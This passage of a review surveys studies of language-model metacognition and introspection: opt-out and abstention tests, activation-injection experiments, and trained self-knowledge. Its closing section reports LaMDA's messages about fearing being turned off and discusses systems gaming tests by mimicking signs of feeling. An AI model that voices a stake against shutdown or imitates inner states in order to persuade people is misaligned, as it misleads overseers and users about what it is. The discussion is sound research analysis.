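| Result | GPQA | SimpleQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| No more changes than after the neutral message | 3 | 2 |
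| More changes, but no clear preference for the second choice | 2 | 3 |
| Preference for the second choice, but probabilities more spread out | 3 | 4 |
| Passed every check | 4 | 3 |

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets. Ackerman suggests that OpenAI's post-training may give models this ability. In the Delegate Game, by contrast, reluctance to delegate lowered the performance of OpenAI's models, so the two tests may draw on separate abilities.

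The contrast between companies depends partly on the third check, which is the least conclusive. Grok 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning failed only that check, on both sets. Ackerman accepts that more evenly spread probabilities don't contradict self-knowledge, since the odd prompt may have confused the models. But the neutral prompt, which differs by only a few words, didn't make the probabilities more even in most of them.

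A model could also pass all three checks in the game by using a public cue. If its own preferences matched popular ones, it could avoid the answer most people would give and choose the next most popular one. The models changed their answers more often when they had been less certain of them. A person who knows exactly what they would have said should find that answer easiest to avoid, so Ackerman concludes that models must at least be simulating themselves differently from people. Models may instead reject the message that their answer was wrong when they strongly favour that answer, which would often be reasonable because the message was sometimes false.

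### Abstaining from a question already answered

Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 factual questions from the same source as Ackerman's, also converted to multiple choice. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%.

These figures give a rough measure of sensitivity, assuming that GPT-4o's answers would have stayed the same had it not abstained. It abstained on 229 of the 363 questions it would have missed (63%) and 337 of the 637 it would have got right (53%). This 10-percentage-point gap corresponds to a type-2 AUROC of 0.55. Yet the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to its answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.90. GPT-4o abstained more often when its probability was lower, but it made poor use of this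 signal. The prompt's cautious wording may be part of the reason.

Four models given the same instructions abstained at very different rates, from 27% to 82% of questions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only above a stated level of confidence, it was much more cautious than instructed. It abstained half the time at a required level of only about 46%, even when it was 80% confident in its answer. Gemma 3 27B was not cautious enough, and abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required level reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instructions, and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question when the required level was 100%. A low abstention rate can therefore result from the wording of the prompt as well as from a lack of monitoring.

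### Why a low guessing rate is not enough

Developers now train models to admit ignorance, and some commercial tests reward it. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions that penalises guessing more than admitting ignorance. The firm argues that a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question and companies to train them to do so.

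*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* explains that the benchmark's "hallucination rate", as the firm calls it, is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't give a right answer. In the firm's autumn 2026 tests, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

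The rate alone isn't enough to conclude that Argon is much better than Astra at judging its limits. For example, three models might each get 60 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Metacognitive sensitivity (gap in decline rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0 points |
| Declines 80% at random | 12 | 8 | 80 | 9% | 0 points |
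| Declines 30 of the 40 it would miss and 10 of the 60 it would get right | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 58 points |

The model that declines at random has the lowest guessing rate but no self-knowledge. Only the last model monitors anything, and its guessing rate is more than twice as high. Telling these cases apart requires the equivalent of forced trials.

In September 2026, the lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis results was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. A model that knows few of the answers can reach a rate of 1% by declining nearly everything, just as an animal could look careful by always choosing the decline button. That may be a sensible policy for a small model, but it doesn't require judging each question separately.

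Comparing a model with its predecessor is more informative when accuracy is also known. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If the two models knew the same facts, the additional questions that Astra declined must have been mostly ones that Sol got wrong. But Astra may also know more, and its extra correct answers would then hide some cases where it declined questions it could have answered.

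Artificial Analysis's main index counts both right answers and guesses, so a model can't do well on it by declining blindly. The firm later ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on this index, and the model guessed on only 11% of the questions it did not get right. Carbon must therefore have declined fairly selectively, but it could have done so by recognising the kinds of question that models usually get wrong.

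### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Letting the model answer first avoids the problem of unscored trials, as it did for the monkeys that bet after answering. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions in six tasks, including learning, attention and social understanding. In five of the tasks, the model answered every question, then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was right. These choices did not affect its score.

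The main measure was the withdraw delta, the percentage of wrong answers that the model withdrew minus the percentage of right answers that it withdrew. This is the same gap in decline rates as before, except that every answer now has a score. Cacioli sorted the models by their behaviour:

- Eight models withdrew selectively, with an average delta of at least 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 39.4, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 31.6.
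- Five models kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. Four were Google's Gemini models, and the other was a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen.
- DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, including correct ones.

The other six fitted none of these patterns consistently.

Cacioli links these groups to Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control, and describes the models that kept everything as consistent with monitoring without control. Their behaviour is equally consistent with no monitoring, since a subject that never withdraws gives no evidence either way. Cacioli suggests that DeepSeek R1's long reasoning raised enough doubts to make it withdraw on principle, but the Qwen model also reasoned at length and kept nearly everything.

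Sonnet's lead depends heavily on one task. Its delta was 8.3 on the learning task and 93.0 on the executive-function task, which mostly involved comparing numbers. Without the executive-function task, its average falls from 39.4 to 26. Sonnet answered 86 of that task's 88 questions correctly (97.7%), and withdrawing both wrong answers and six right ones would produce a delta of 93.0. Very accurate models make too few errors for a reliable estimate, and a model that made none would have no delta.

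Cacioli also asked each model each question only once, so nobody knows how stable the groups are. Moving the cut-offs by five percentage points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. Only eight models stayed in the same group across all six tasks.

More accurate models were not generally better at judging their answers. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for its withdraw delta, while Haiku ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for delta. The correlation between accuracy and delta was 0.16, which is closer to no relationship than to the largely inverted rankings Cacioli describes. Larger models were not consistently better either. On the task designed to measure metacognition, the delta rose with size among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, fell among Qwen models and stayed flat among Google's Gemma models.

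In the sixth task, a model chose in advance whether to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline for a quarter. If a hint guaranteed a right answer, a model should ask for one only when its chance of success without help was below 50%. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 each answered 98.6% of the 72 questions directly, while Haiku asked for a hint on 13.9%. Cacioli infers that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers afterwards but don't regulate their approach beforehand. But they may have had little reason to ask for hints, since Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit and GPT-5.4 earned 84%. DeepSeek R1 declined all but one question and earned about a quarter of the credit.

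### Asking for a number instead

*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026) starts from Smith's uncertainty-response experiments but leaves out the uncertainty response. In the study, 87 people and 87 separate runs of GPT-4 answered the same 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan. Twenty questions had two options, twenty had four and twenty were open-ended. After each answer, the person or model gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100%.

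| | Accuracy: people | Accuracy: GPT-4 | Confidence: people | Confidence: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73% | 87% | 72% | 95% |
| Four options | 73% | 88% | 70% | 97% |
| Open | 52% | 78% | 56% | 93% |

People's confidence fell along with their accuracy on the open questions, while GPT-4's barely changed. GPT-4's average confidence was above 75% even on questions it always got wrong. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 lacks robust metacognition, or at least that its metacognition differs greatly from people's.

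GPT-4's confidence ratings still contained some information about whether its answers were right. Its type-2 AUROC was 0.73 on two-option questions and 0.78 on open questions, not significantly different from people's 0.70 and 0.81. On four-option questions its AUROC was 0.40, because it was slightly more confident when wrong. With 88% accuracy on 20 questions, each run contained only two or three errors. If GPT-4 made the same errors each time, a couple of questions could account for this result. Repeating the test 87 times doesn't solve this problem, because every run tests the same model.

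The study gave GPT-4 no way to opt out, so it also can't show whether GPT-4 would have acted on its doubts. A subject that reports 96% confidence in its right answers and 85% in its wrong ones sounds overconfident, but it could still choose well when to decline if it passed whenever its confidence fell below 90%. The ratings are also self-reports, which the animal tests avoid. Yoshizawa and colleagues recognise the limitation and suggest a betting game in which the model may refuse to bet.

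The question's wording matters too. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 tasks and rate several aspects of their performance. Ratings of how much effort a task took, or of the model's own ability, usually predicted errors at least as well as its confidence rating did. On standard tasks, the best single rating had an AUROC that was on average about 0.10 higher than that of confidence for commercial models and 0.08 higher for open ones. A test that asks only about confidence may therefore underestimate how well a model's ratings can predict its errors.

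### Paying for help that cannot pay off

A subject with good metacognitive sensitivity may still choose badly if it ignores the payoffs. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, separated these abilities by letting models buy an expert's answer. A right answer earned one point whoever gave it, and a wrong one earned nothing. The prompt stated how often the expert was right and how much asking would cost, as a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting. A model aiming for the highest score should ask when

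chance of being right alone < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting charge.

If the expert is right 80% of the time and the two penalties are 0.1 each, the model should ask the expert whenever its own chance of being right is below 60%.

At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert scored at most −0.5, even when the expert was right. A model that answered alone could never score below zero, so asking was a mistake whatever the model knew. Seven open models still asked on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials at this charge. The researchers also tested 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, at six waiting charges. At the highest charge, 28 of the 46 reliably asked more than 5% of the time, and 16 asked more than half the time.

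The models still asked for help more often when they were less confident, as measured by their answer probabilities on the same questions without an expert. When waiting was free, the seven models asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth they were most confident about. Opt-out tests are designed to detect this kind of relationship, and it appeared even though the models were also needlessly losing points.

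The models barely adjusted their requests for help to the expert's accuracy. When there was no charge for help and the expert's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the highest-scoring policy would have raised requests by at least 42 percentage points in every model. The observed changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Adding a small charge for waiting raised requests by 12 to 14 points in four models. In a separate test, mentioning that the expert would reply after zero seconds increased requests in five of the seven models, although it added no charge.

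All seven models could read and compare the numbers, picking the larger of two at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to work out from the stated accuracies and costs which action would score more, they were right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. A model that has to calculate payoffs from its instructions may therefore fail an opt-out test even if it has a good sense of what it knows. But the seven models were fairly small, and You and colleagues had turned off their step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped with the calculations. The researchers had also excluded models that almost never or almost always asked for help when it was free and 80% accurate.

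In another experiment, eight models could send trivia questions to a larger model. You and colleagues then made the decision for them by applying the scoring rule to each model's stated confidence in its answer. This raised the average score by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. A simpler rule did just as well by replacing the confidence ratings with the model's average accuracy on other questions, which an outsider could calculate.

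Image-reading models showed a similar weakness when tested on whether they could tell which kinds of visual task to hand over. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports that a model's answer probabilities contain some information specific to that model. But choosing what to hand over by those probabilities scored 0.22, while choosing by the average accuracy of other models scored 0.84. Similarly, a table of question difficulty was the better guide for the students Nelson and colleagues tested in 1986.

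## Do the models' choices rest on internal states or on cues in the input?

Hampton's friend could judge about as well as you whether you would be able to answer a six-year-old's question, because he knew your training and the child's age. With a language model, anything in the prompt that predicts difficulty, such as an obscure name or a technical subject, can serve as a public cue. The friend's counterpart is an outside predictor, such as another model or a simple classifier, that reads the same prompt. If it predicts the model's errors or internal states as well as the model does, the model's success gives no reason to think that it used private information.

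Ackerman controlled for the influence of surface cues on models' choices, but researchers can control only for the cues they think of. Others have compared models with outside observers, or changed a model's internal state while keeping its prompt the same. Much as in the animal research, a positive result was reported, then critics proposed a simpler mechanism that could produce it, and then researchers designed a better control.

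### How much may the outsider do?

Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), proposed a lightweight definition that doesn't require comparing the model with an outside observer. A model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then inferred from the sentence whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word, was high or low.

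In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this counts too much as introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it gives an AI more reliable information about its own internal states than an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could get with the same amount of computation or less.

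The limit on computation matters because outsiders can inspect a language model far more thoroughly than a monkey. Given enough computing time, an engineer with the model's weights might work out almost anything about it. With the limit, a model that could read its temperature from its own internal workings would still count as introspecting if an outsider needed much more computation to find the same value. The model may also make mistakes, as long as it makes fewer than the outsider. The standard is still demanding enough that Nelson's students would fail it, because a table of question difficulty predicted their memory better than their own rankings did, unless such a table counts as special knowledge.

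Song and colleagues tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking them to write factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models then judged the temperature behind sentences written by themselves and by one another. They did no better than guessing, and no better on their own sentences than on other models'.

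### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They ran a model on sentences describing moral and immoral acts and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then chose a direction in activation space and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 by where its average activation fell along that direction. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one.

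Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples. It learned fastest when the direction in its activations separated moral from immoral sentences, but it also did fairly well on some directions with no obvious meaning, especially those along which its activations varied widely. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their activations, though far from all. They did not claim to have found abilities beyond in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They argued that their method had the advantage of specifying exactly which internal state the model had to report.

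The labels were computed from activations that the sentences themselves produced, so a model could predict them from the sentences' meaning, since those labelled 1 describe decent behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by shuffling the moral and immoral labels before fitting the direction. The new direction was still a real feature of the model's activations, so a model with access to them could in principle report it, but it no longer matched anything in the sentences' meaning. Accuracy fell close to what the model would have scored by always giving the more common label.

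Ji-An's group trained a simple classifier for the directions they had found without using moral labels. They trained it on the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any layer has processed it, so it had information about which words a sentence contained but not about how the model processed them. Given the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model's own labelling.

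The two results have different weaknesses. Even a subject with perfect access to its activations cannot identify an arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions from a few hundred examples, so failure on shuffled labels might have been inevitable. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on a Qwen model that accepts prompts long enough to hold enough examples, and the result held. The classifier shows that a model could have succeeded from the words alone, but not that it did. The simulated animals that Smith's group built in 2008 had the same limitation.

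The classifiers also did well on a task from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues about conflicting beliefs. A model might know that Paris is the capital of France while its prompt says that Rome is. The researchers scored how strongly each city featured in the model's activations, sorted the scores into three groups and had the model predict the group. Classifiers that saw only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" were right 50% to 57% of the time, against 42% to 54% for the models. Singh's group suspects that the classifiers relied on something like how common the names are, which would be a public cue.

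Ji-An's group also asked models to shift their activations towards one label, and the models partly succeeded, even when the researchers dictated the reply. But a model that has seen kind acts labelled 1 can prepare to write about a kind act without knowing anything about its activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed that clue. Their models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and were supposed to raise a score from 0 to 100 that they received after each turn. The prompt never explained what the score measured. In one condition it rose as the activations became more positive in sentiment, in another it fell, and in a third it was random.

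Across four models, three kinds of content, five depths and two measures, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. All the effects were small, and 24 of the 45 came from the sentiment sentences. This is more than chance would produce, but the scores themselves could have caused the differences. In the sentiment sessions at the middle layer, positivity drifted upwards in all three conditions, including the random one. This drift would have raised the scores when they rewarded positivity, which might make the conversation more cheerful, and lowered them when they rewarded negativity. The conditions could therefore diverge without any deliberate control. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the earlier findings do not rule out superficial mechanisms, and accept that failing their test doesn't prove that a model lacks control.

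### Changing the activations and leaving the text alone

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided the problem of public cues by intervening inside the model. Washburn's group had similarly used a magnetic pulse on a monkey. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents the concept. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the pattern to its activations. The prompt was the same on every trial, so someone reading it could only guess whether a thought had been injected.

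To succeed, a model had to say it noticed a thought before mentioning the concept, then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced an unrelated word into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of that word into the activations before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text, even though Lindsey had not asked it to examine its thoughts.

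Lindsey concluded that current models have "some functional introspective awareness", but that it is highly unreliable and its mechanism might be shallow. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires a self-report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes and not to be inferred from the model's own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, such as a representation of "a thought about love" and not just an impulse to say "love". Lindsey acknowledged having only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

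An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey found no such tendency in Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions to which the answer was no. In the small models that *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) examines, however, injections also made "yes" more likely on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. That bias cannot be the whole explanation in larger models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected well and injected the difference between the two concepts, then the exact opposite of that pattern. The model detected both in 23.3% of pairs, which should not happen if detection came only from a push towards "yes" along a single direction.

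*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can tell that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify the concept researchers injected, and often guess common words instead.

Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect changes to their activations in particular or anything odd. They added what they called a "gaslight" condition, in which about 20 sentences at the start of the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must bring it up. Nothing touched the model's activations directly. With only two answers available, "injected" and "not injected", the models reported an injection on these shares of trials:

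| Model | No intervention | Activations changed | Misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported injections more than four times as often in response to misleading prompts as in response to actual injections. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, also falsely reported injections in response to misleading prompts.

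A model with only two answers to choose from can't report that the prompt is influencing it, so Singh's group added "prompt manipulation" as a third. Llama 3.1 70B still performed near chance. With one wording of the instructions, it answered "injection" on 40% of real injection trials and "prompt manipulation" on 38%. On the misleading prompts, it chose "no intervention" 55% of the time.

This last figure makes the test harder to interpret. Anyone reading those prompts would see that they pushed a concept, so a model that missed it may have been confused by the task instead of lacking access to its own states. The injections also differed from Lindsey's. The researchers used the layer at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama 3.1 70B in the main version was layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's best layer was about two-thirds of the way through. A change made so early goes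 through nearly all the processing that a change in the words would, so the two may be harder to tell apart. Neither point undermines Singh and colleagues' limited conclusion that telling injected trials from normal ones doesn't show that a model tracks interventions on its activations, since a general sensitivity to oddness would give the same result.

### A threshold alarm

Singh and colleagues argue that even if a model distinguished injections from misleading prompts perfectly, this would not be introspection in the strong sense, because privileged access is only one of two conditions. The other is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was a guess".

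They illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation exceeds a threshold. If injections make activations larger, the rule will detect them reliably. It uses information that someone reading only the prompt would not have, and its report is true and caused by the state it describes. But the rule does not represent the activation as altered, just as a smoke alarm does not represent a fire as dangerous. Carruthers made the same objection about monkeys that act on a weak memory without representing it as weak, and Singh's group cites that debate as a precedent.

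Predicting one's own behaviour can meet the first condition without the second. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But the model could have worked out its answer and then checked it for the property in question, such as whether it contained a certain letter. An outsider couldn't easily do this, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own states. The advantage may also come only from similarity, since Lindsey reports an argument from Song and other researchers that models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) leaves open whether models have privileged access without special training, and suggests testing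 its own method by training a different model to predict the first one's reports.

Singh's group offers no direct test for second-order computation, but lists evidence that would make it more plausible:

- The signal should respond to every relevant kind of abnormality if it represents "my processing is abnormal". This resembles a transfer test.
- Other parts of the model should use the signal as information about its processing, for example to hedge an answer.
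- Researchers should be able to separate the signal's supposed meaning from the cue that triggers it. For the alarm, they could make activations large without an injection, or inject something without making them larger.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this programme in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the ten positions or nowhere, while keeping the text the same. The model had to give the position or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, three small models identified the correct position on 44% to 66% of injected trials, where random guessing among the positions would give 10%. They correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. These figures are favourable because the researchers had kept the concepts that each model located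 best in earlier trials.

A bias toward answering "yes" could not have helped the models name the right position. When the researchers injected random patterns of the same size, the models did worse than guessing, so an alarm that responds only to size doesn't explain the result. When the researchers put the concept's name into the text instead of injecting the concept, the models seldom picked out that word. This is some evidence that they were not responding to just anything odd, although one unrelated word in a list is a much milder disturbance than 20 sentences about an obsession.

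The group also found that some attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, affected whether the model reported a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the first set of heads to their normal values, the model stopped reporting positions even though the later heads still carried the location. Similarly, silencing parts of a macaque's frontal cortex impaired its judgments about its memory but not its recognition.

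Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can also be introspection. They say that, on Lindsey's criteria, detecting a change in one's own state counts as introspection if the report depends on the change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. Singh's group could accept all their results and answer that a circuit with separate parts for detecting whether a change occurred and where is a more elaborate anomaly detector. Much of the remaining disagreement is over how much the word "introspection" requires, as it was between Proust and Carruthers.

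Some internal states affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pain state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it in the activations at the point where the model formed its answer. When asked about the state, however, the model hardly ever reported it more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error.

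### Training as reinforcement history

Post-training is a language model's reward history, and it may have taught the model to say "I don't know" about some topics without checking what it knows. It also affects whether models detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared versions of the open model OLMo from successive stages of training. The version trained only to predict text claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. Training on example replies didn't help. The ability appeared after preference training, which shows the model pairs of replies and pushes it towards the better one. Preference data from any single subject area produced the ability to some extent, and no area was essential, so the model had probably not learned a specific lesson about injections.

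Training can suppress reports too. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength, but 63.8% after the researchers removed the pattern in its activations that drives refusals. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that training to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts. A model may therefore say "no" out of trained habit, just as a monkey may rarely opt out because it likes to gamble.

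If the reward history is the problem, a researcher can train a model with known rewards and then test what it learned. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked small models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy, and adjusted the model towards the copies that scored highest. A model earned two points for saying "yes" when its answer was right, none for saying "yes" when its answer was wrong, and one for saying "no" whatever its answer. It therefore gained nothing by deliberately answering wrongly and claiming ignorance.

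The sensitivity score compares how often the model had said "yes" when its answer was right and when it was wrong. Each share is converted to a position on a bell curve, and the score is the distance between the two positions. A score of zero means that the model's "yes" doesn't predict whether its answer is right. A subject that declined 10 of the 60 questions it would get right and 30 of the 40 it would miss would score about 1.6. Training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT 5.2 at 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.95, both much larger models from late 2025.

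The trained models also did better on a prompt not used in training, which told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The Qwen model's replies matched its knowledge on 78% of questions, up from 60%. This tests transfer to a new response format, but the questions were still trivia, so a model that had learned which kinds of trivia it tends to miss could have used that cue in both formats.

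Park and colleagues therefore used questions about fictional events, which no model could have seen in ordinary text. Before any teaching, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 1.45% of them right, through lucky matches with common words. After the researchers taught it half of the question-and-answer pairs, it got 52% right. They then gave it the rewarded training on trivia and asked it whether it knew the answers to the fictional questions.

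Like Hampton's trials without a sample image, this design lets the experimenters control what goes into memory, so they know which answers the model has had a chance to learn. Knowing which real facts are obscure would not help, because the questions are about fictional facts that nobody outside the experiment knows. The design improves on the no-sample trials in one respect, because a question looks the same to an onlooker whether or not the model has studied the answer.

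Sensitivity on the invented facts was 0.20 after the teaching and 0.65 after the trivia training. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model refers to its internal states. But unless one of their figures is a misprint, the 0.65 depends on a handful of answers. After the trivia training, the model got 51.09% of the questions right, so it would have been correct about itself on the other 48.91% if it had said "no, I don't know" every time. It was correct about itself on 48.97%. With a sensitivity of 0.65, that is possible only if it said "yes" to about one question in a thousand. Before the trivia training, it was correct about itself more often, on 53.92% of the questions.

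Even after a clear result, the model might be relying on familiarity, recognising a question it has studied without checking whether it can recall the answer. Lindsey mentions earlier work in which a model's mechanism for recognising a familiar name appeared to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. Familiarity would be a private signal, since an outsider without the list of taught questions could not use it, but it would not be a check on the memory itself. Researchers could test for it by teaching the model some questions with their answers and showing it others without answers. A model that says "yes" equally often to both is responding to familiarity.

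A study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, taught models preferences instead of facts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned to choose things like flats or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with randomly chosen priorities. The training showed the models example choices but not the priorities behind them. When asked in a separate conversation how much weight they gave each feature, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights driving their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training could only guess from common sense, and their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

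Random priorities rule out guessing from what people usually want, and separate conversations prevent a model from reading its own earlier choices. An outsider could still estimate these priorities by collecting enough of the model's choices, so whether the models had privileged access depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. A model may also have learned a fact about its preferences during training and later recalled it like any other fact. Similarly, someone whose friends have always called them impatient can accurately report being impatient without noticing any impatience at the time.

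## Can any test avoid the introspective language a model has learned?

A language model learned to talk about inner states mostly from people's descriptions of their own. Lindsey, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, calls such descriptions a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent. By contrast, a person who says they are impatient because their friends have always said so has at least learned it from remarks about themselves.

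The main argument for testing models as psychologists test animals is that a model may have copied its words, so its choices should be better evidence. Ackerman applied this reasoning strictly. In the baseline test, models sometimes declined short-answer questions without being offered that option, and they generally explained that they did not know the answer. Ackerman left those questions out of the analysis and did not count the explanations as evidence of introspection.

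But showing that words are poor evidence doesn't make choices good evidence. The same weights produce both, and the same training shaped them.

### Where a model's self-descriptions come from

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced one kind of self-description to its source. The study used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers have published saved copies from many points in training. Šekrst tested 66 copies from pretraining, when a model only learns to predict text, and three versions of OLMo 2 from post-training, and also counted phrases in four collections of training text.

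The stock sentence chatbots use to deny being conscious was almost absent from the text used in the first stage of training. It was common in the example dialogues that developers used next, which contained about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in the first stage. After training on these dialogues, the model normally spoke as an AI, and preference training then suppressed its remaining claims to be conscious.

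Chat models receive text with hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst left these markers out, most of the trained self-description disappeared, a bigger effect than any deliberate rewording of the question had. The trained model also described a typical human day when asked to write its own diary, but produced AI-like content in 12 of 25 entries when asked to write as a fictional AI.

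Šekrst argues that a machine's statement is evidence of the state it reports only if the statement is about that machine and depends on that state. Šekrst applies this to denials too, so a model trained to say that it isn't conscious provides no evidence by saying so. None of the models in the study met both conditions, but they had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and much larger ones may differ. The study concerned talk about consciousness, and its results might not hold for "I don't know".

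The two conditions also apply to choices. A model may pass on a question because people in general find it hard, in which case the choice isn't about the model. Or it may pass because its developers rewarded passing on that subject, regardless of its present state. But opt-outs have an advantage over statements about fear, because researchers can score the answer the model would have given.

### The gaming problem

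The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe the wider difficulty in an essay that YFile (2023), a York University news site, reproduced. In 2022 LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, produced messages telling the engineer Blake Lemoine that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off". Such words from a person would be evidence of fear, but LaMDA's training data were full of information about which descriptions of feelings people believe. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. A system without feelings can use human-generated data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it has them, even with no intention to deceive, so the behaviour is no longer evidence of feeling.

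A system can game a test without using language. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that responds to pressure with pained facial expressions modelled on human ones, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. Nobody designed the robot to fool anyone, but its expressions are not evidence that it feels pain. Similarly, a model that chooses "pass" whenever it meets an obscure name may be copying what people say about obscure names.

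Andrews and Birch think the problem doesn't arise for octopuses and crabs, which have never learned from human data. They think that when such an animal shows a long and varied list of signs of sentience, the best explanation is that it is sentient. Critics could likewise suspect the monkeys in opt-out experiments of following rewards or visible cues, but not of copying written descriptions of how uncertain subjects behave.

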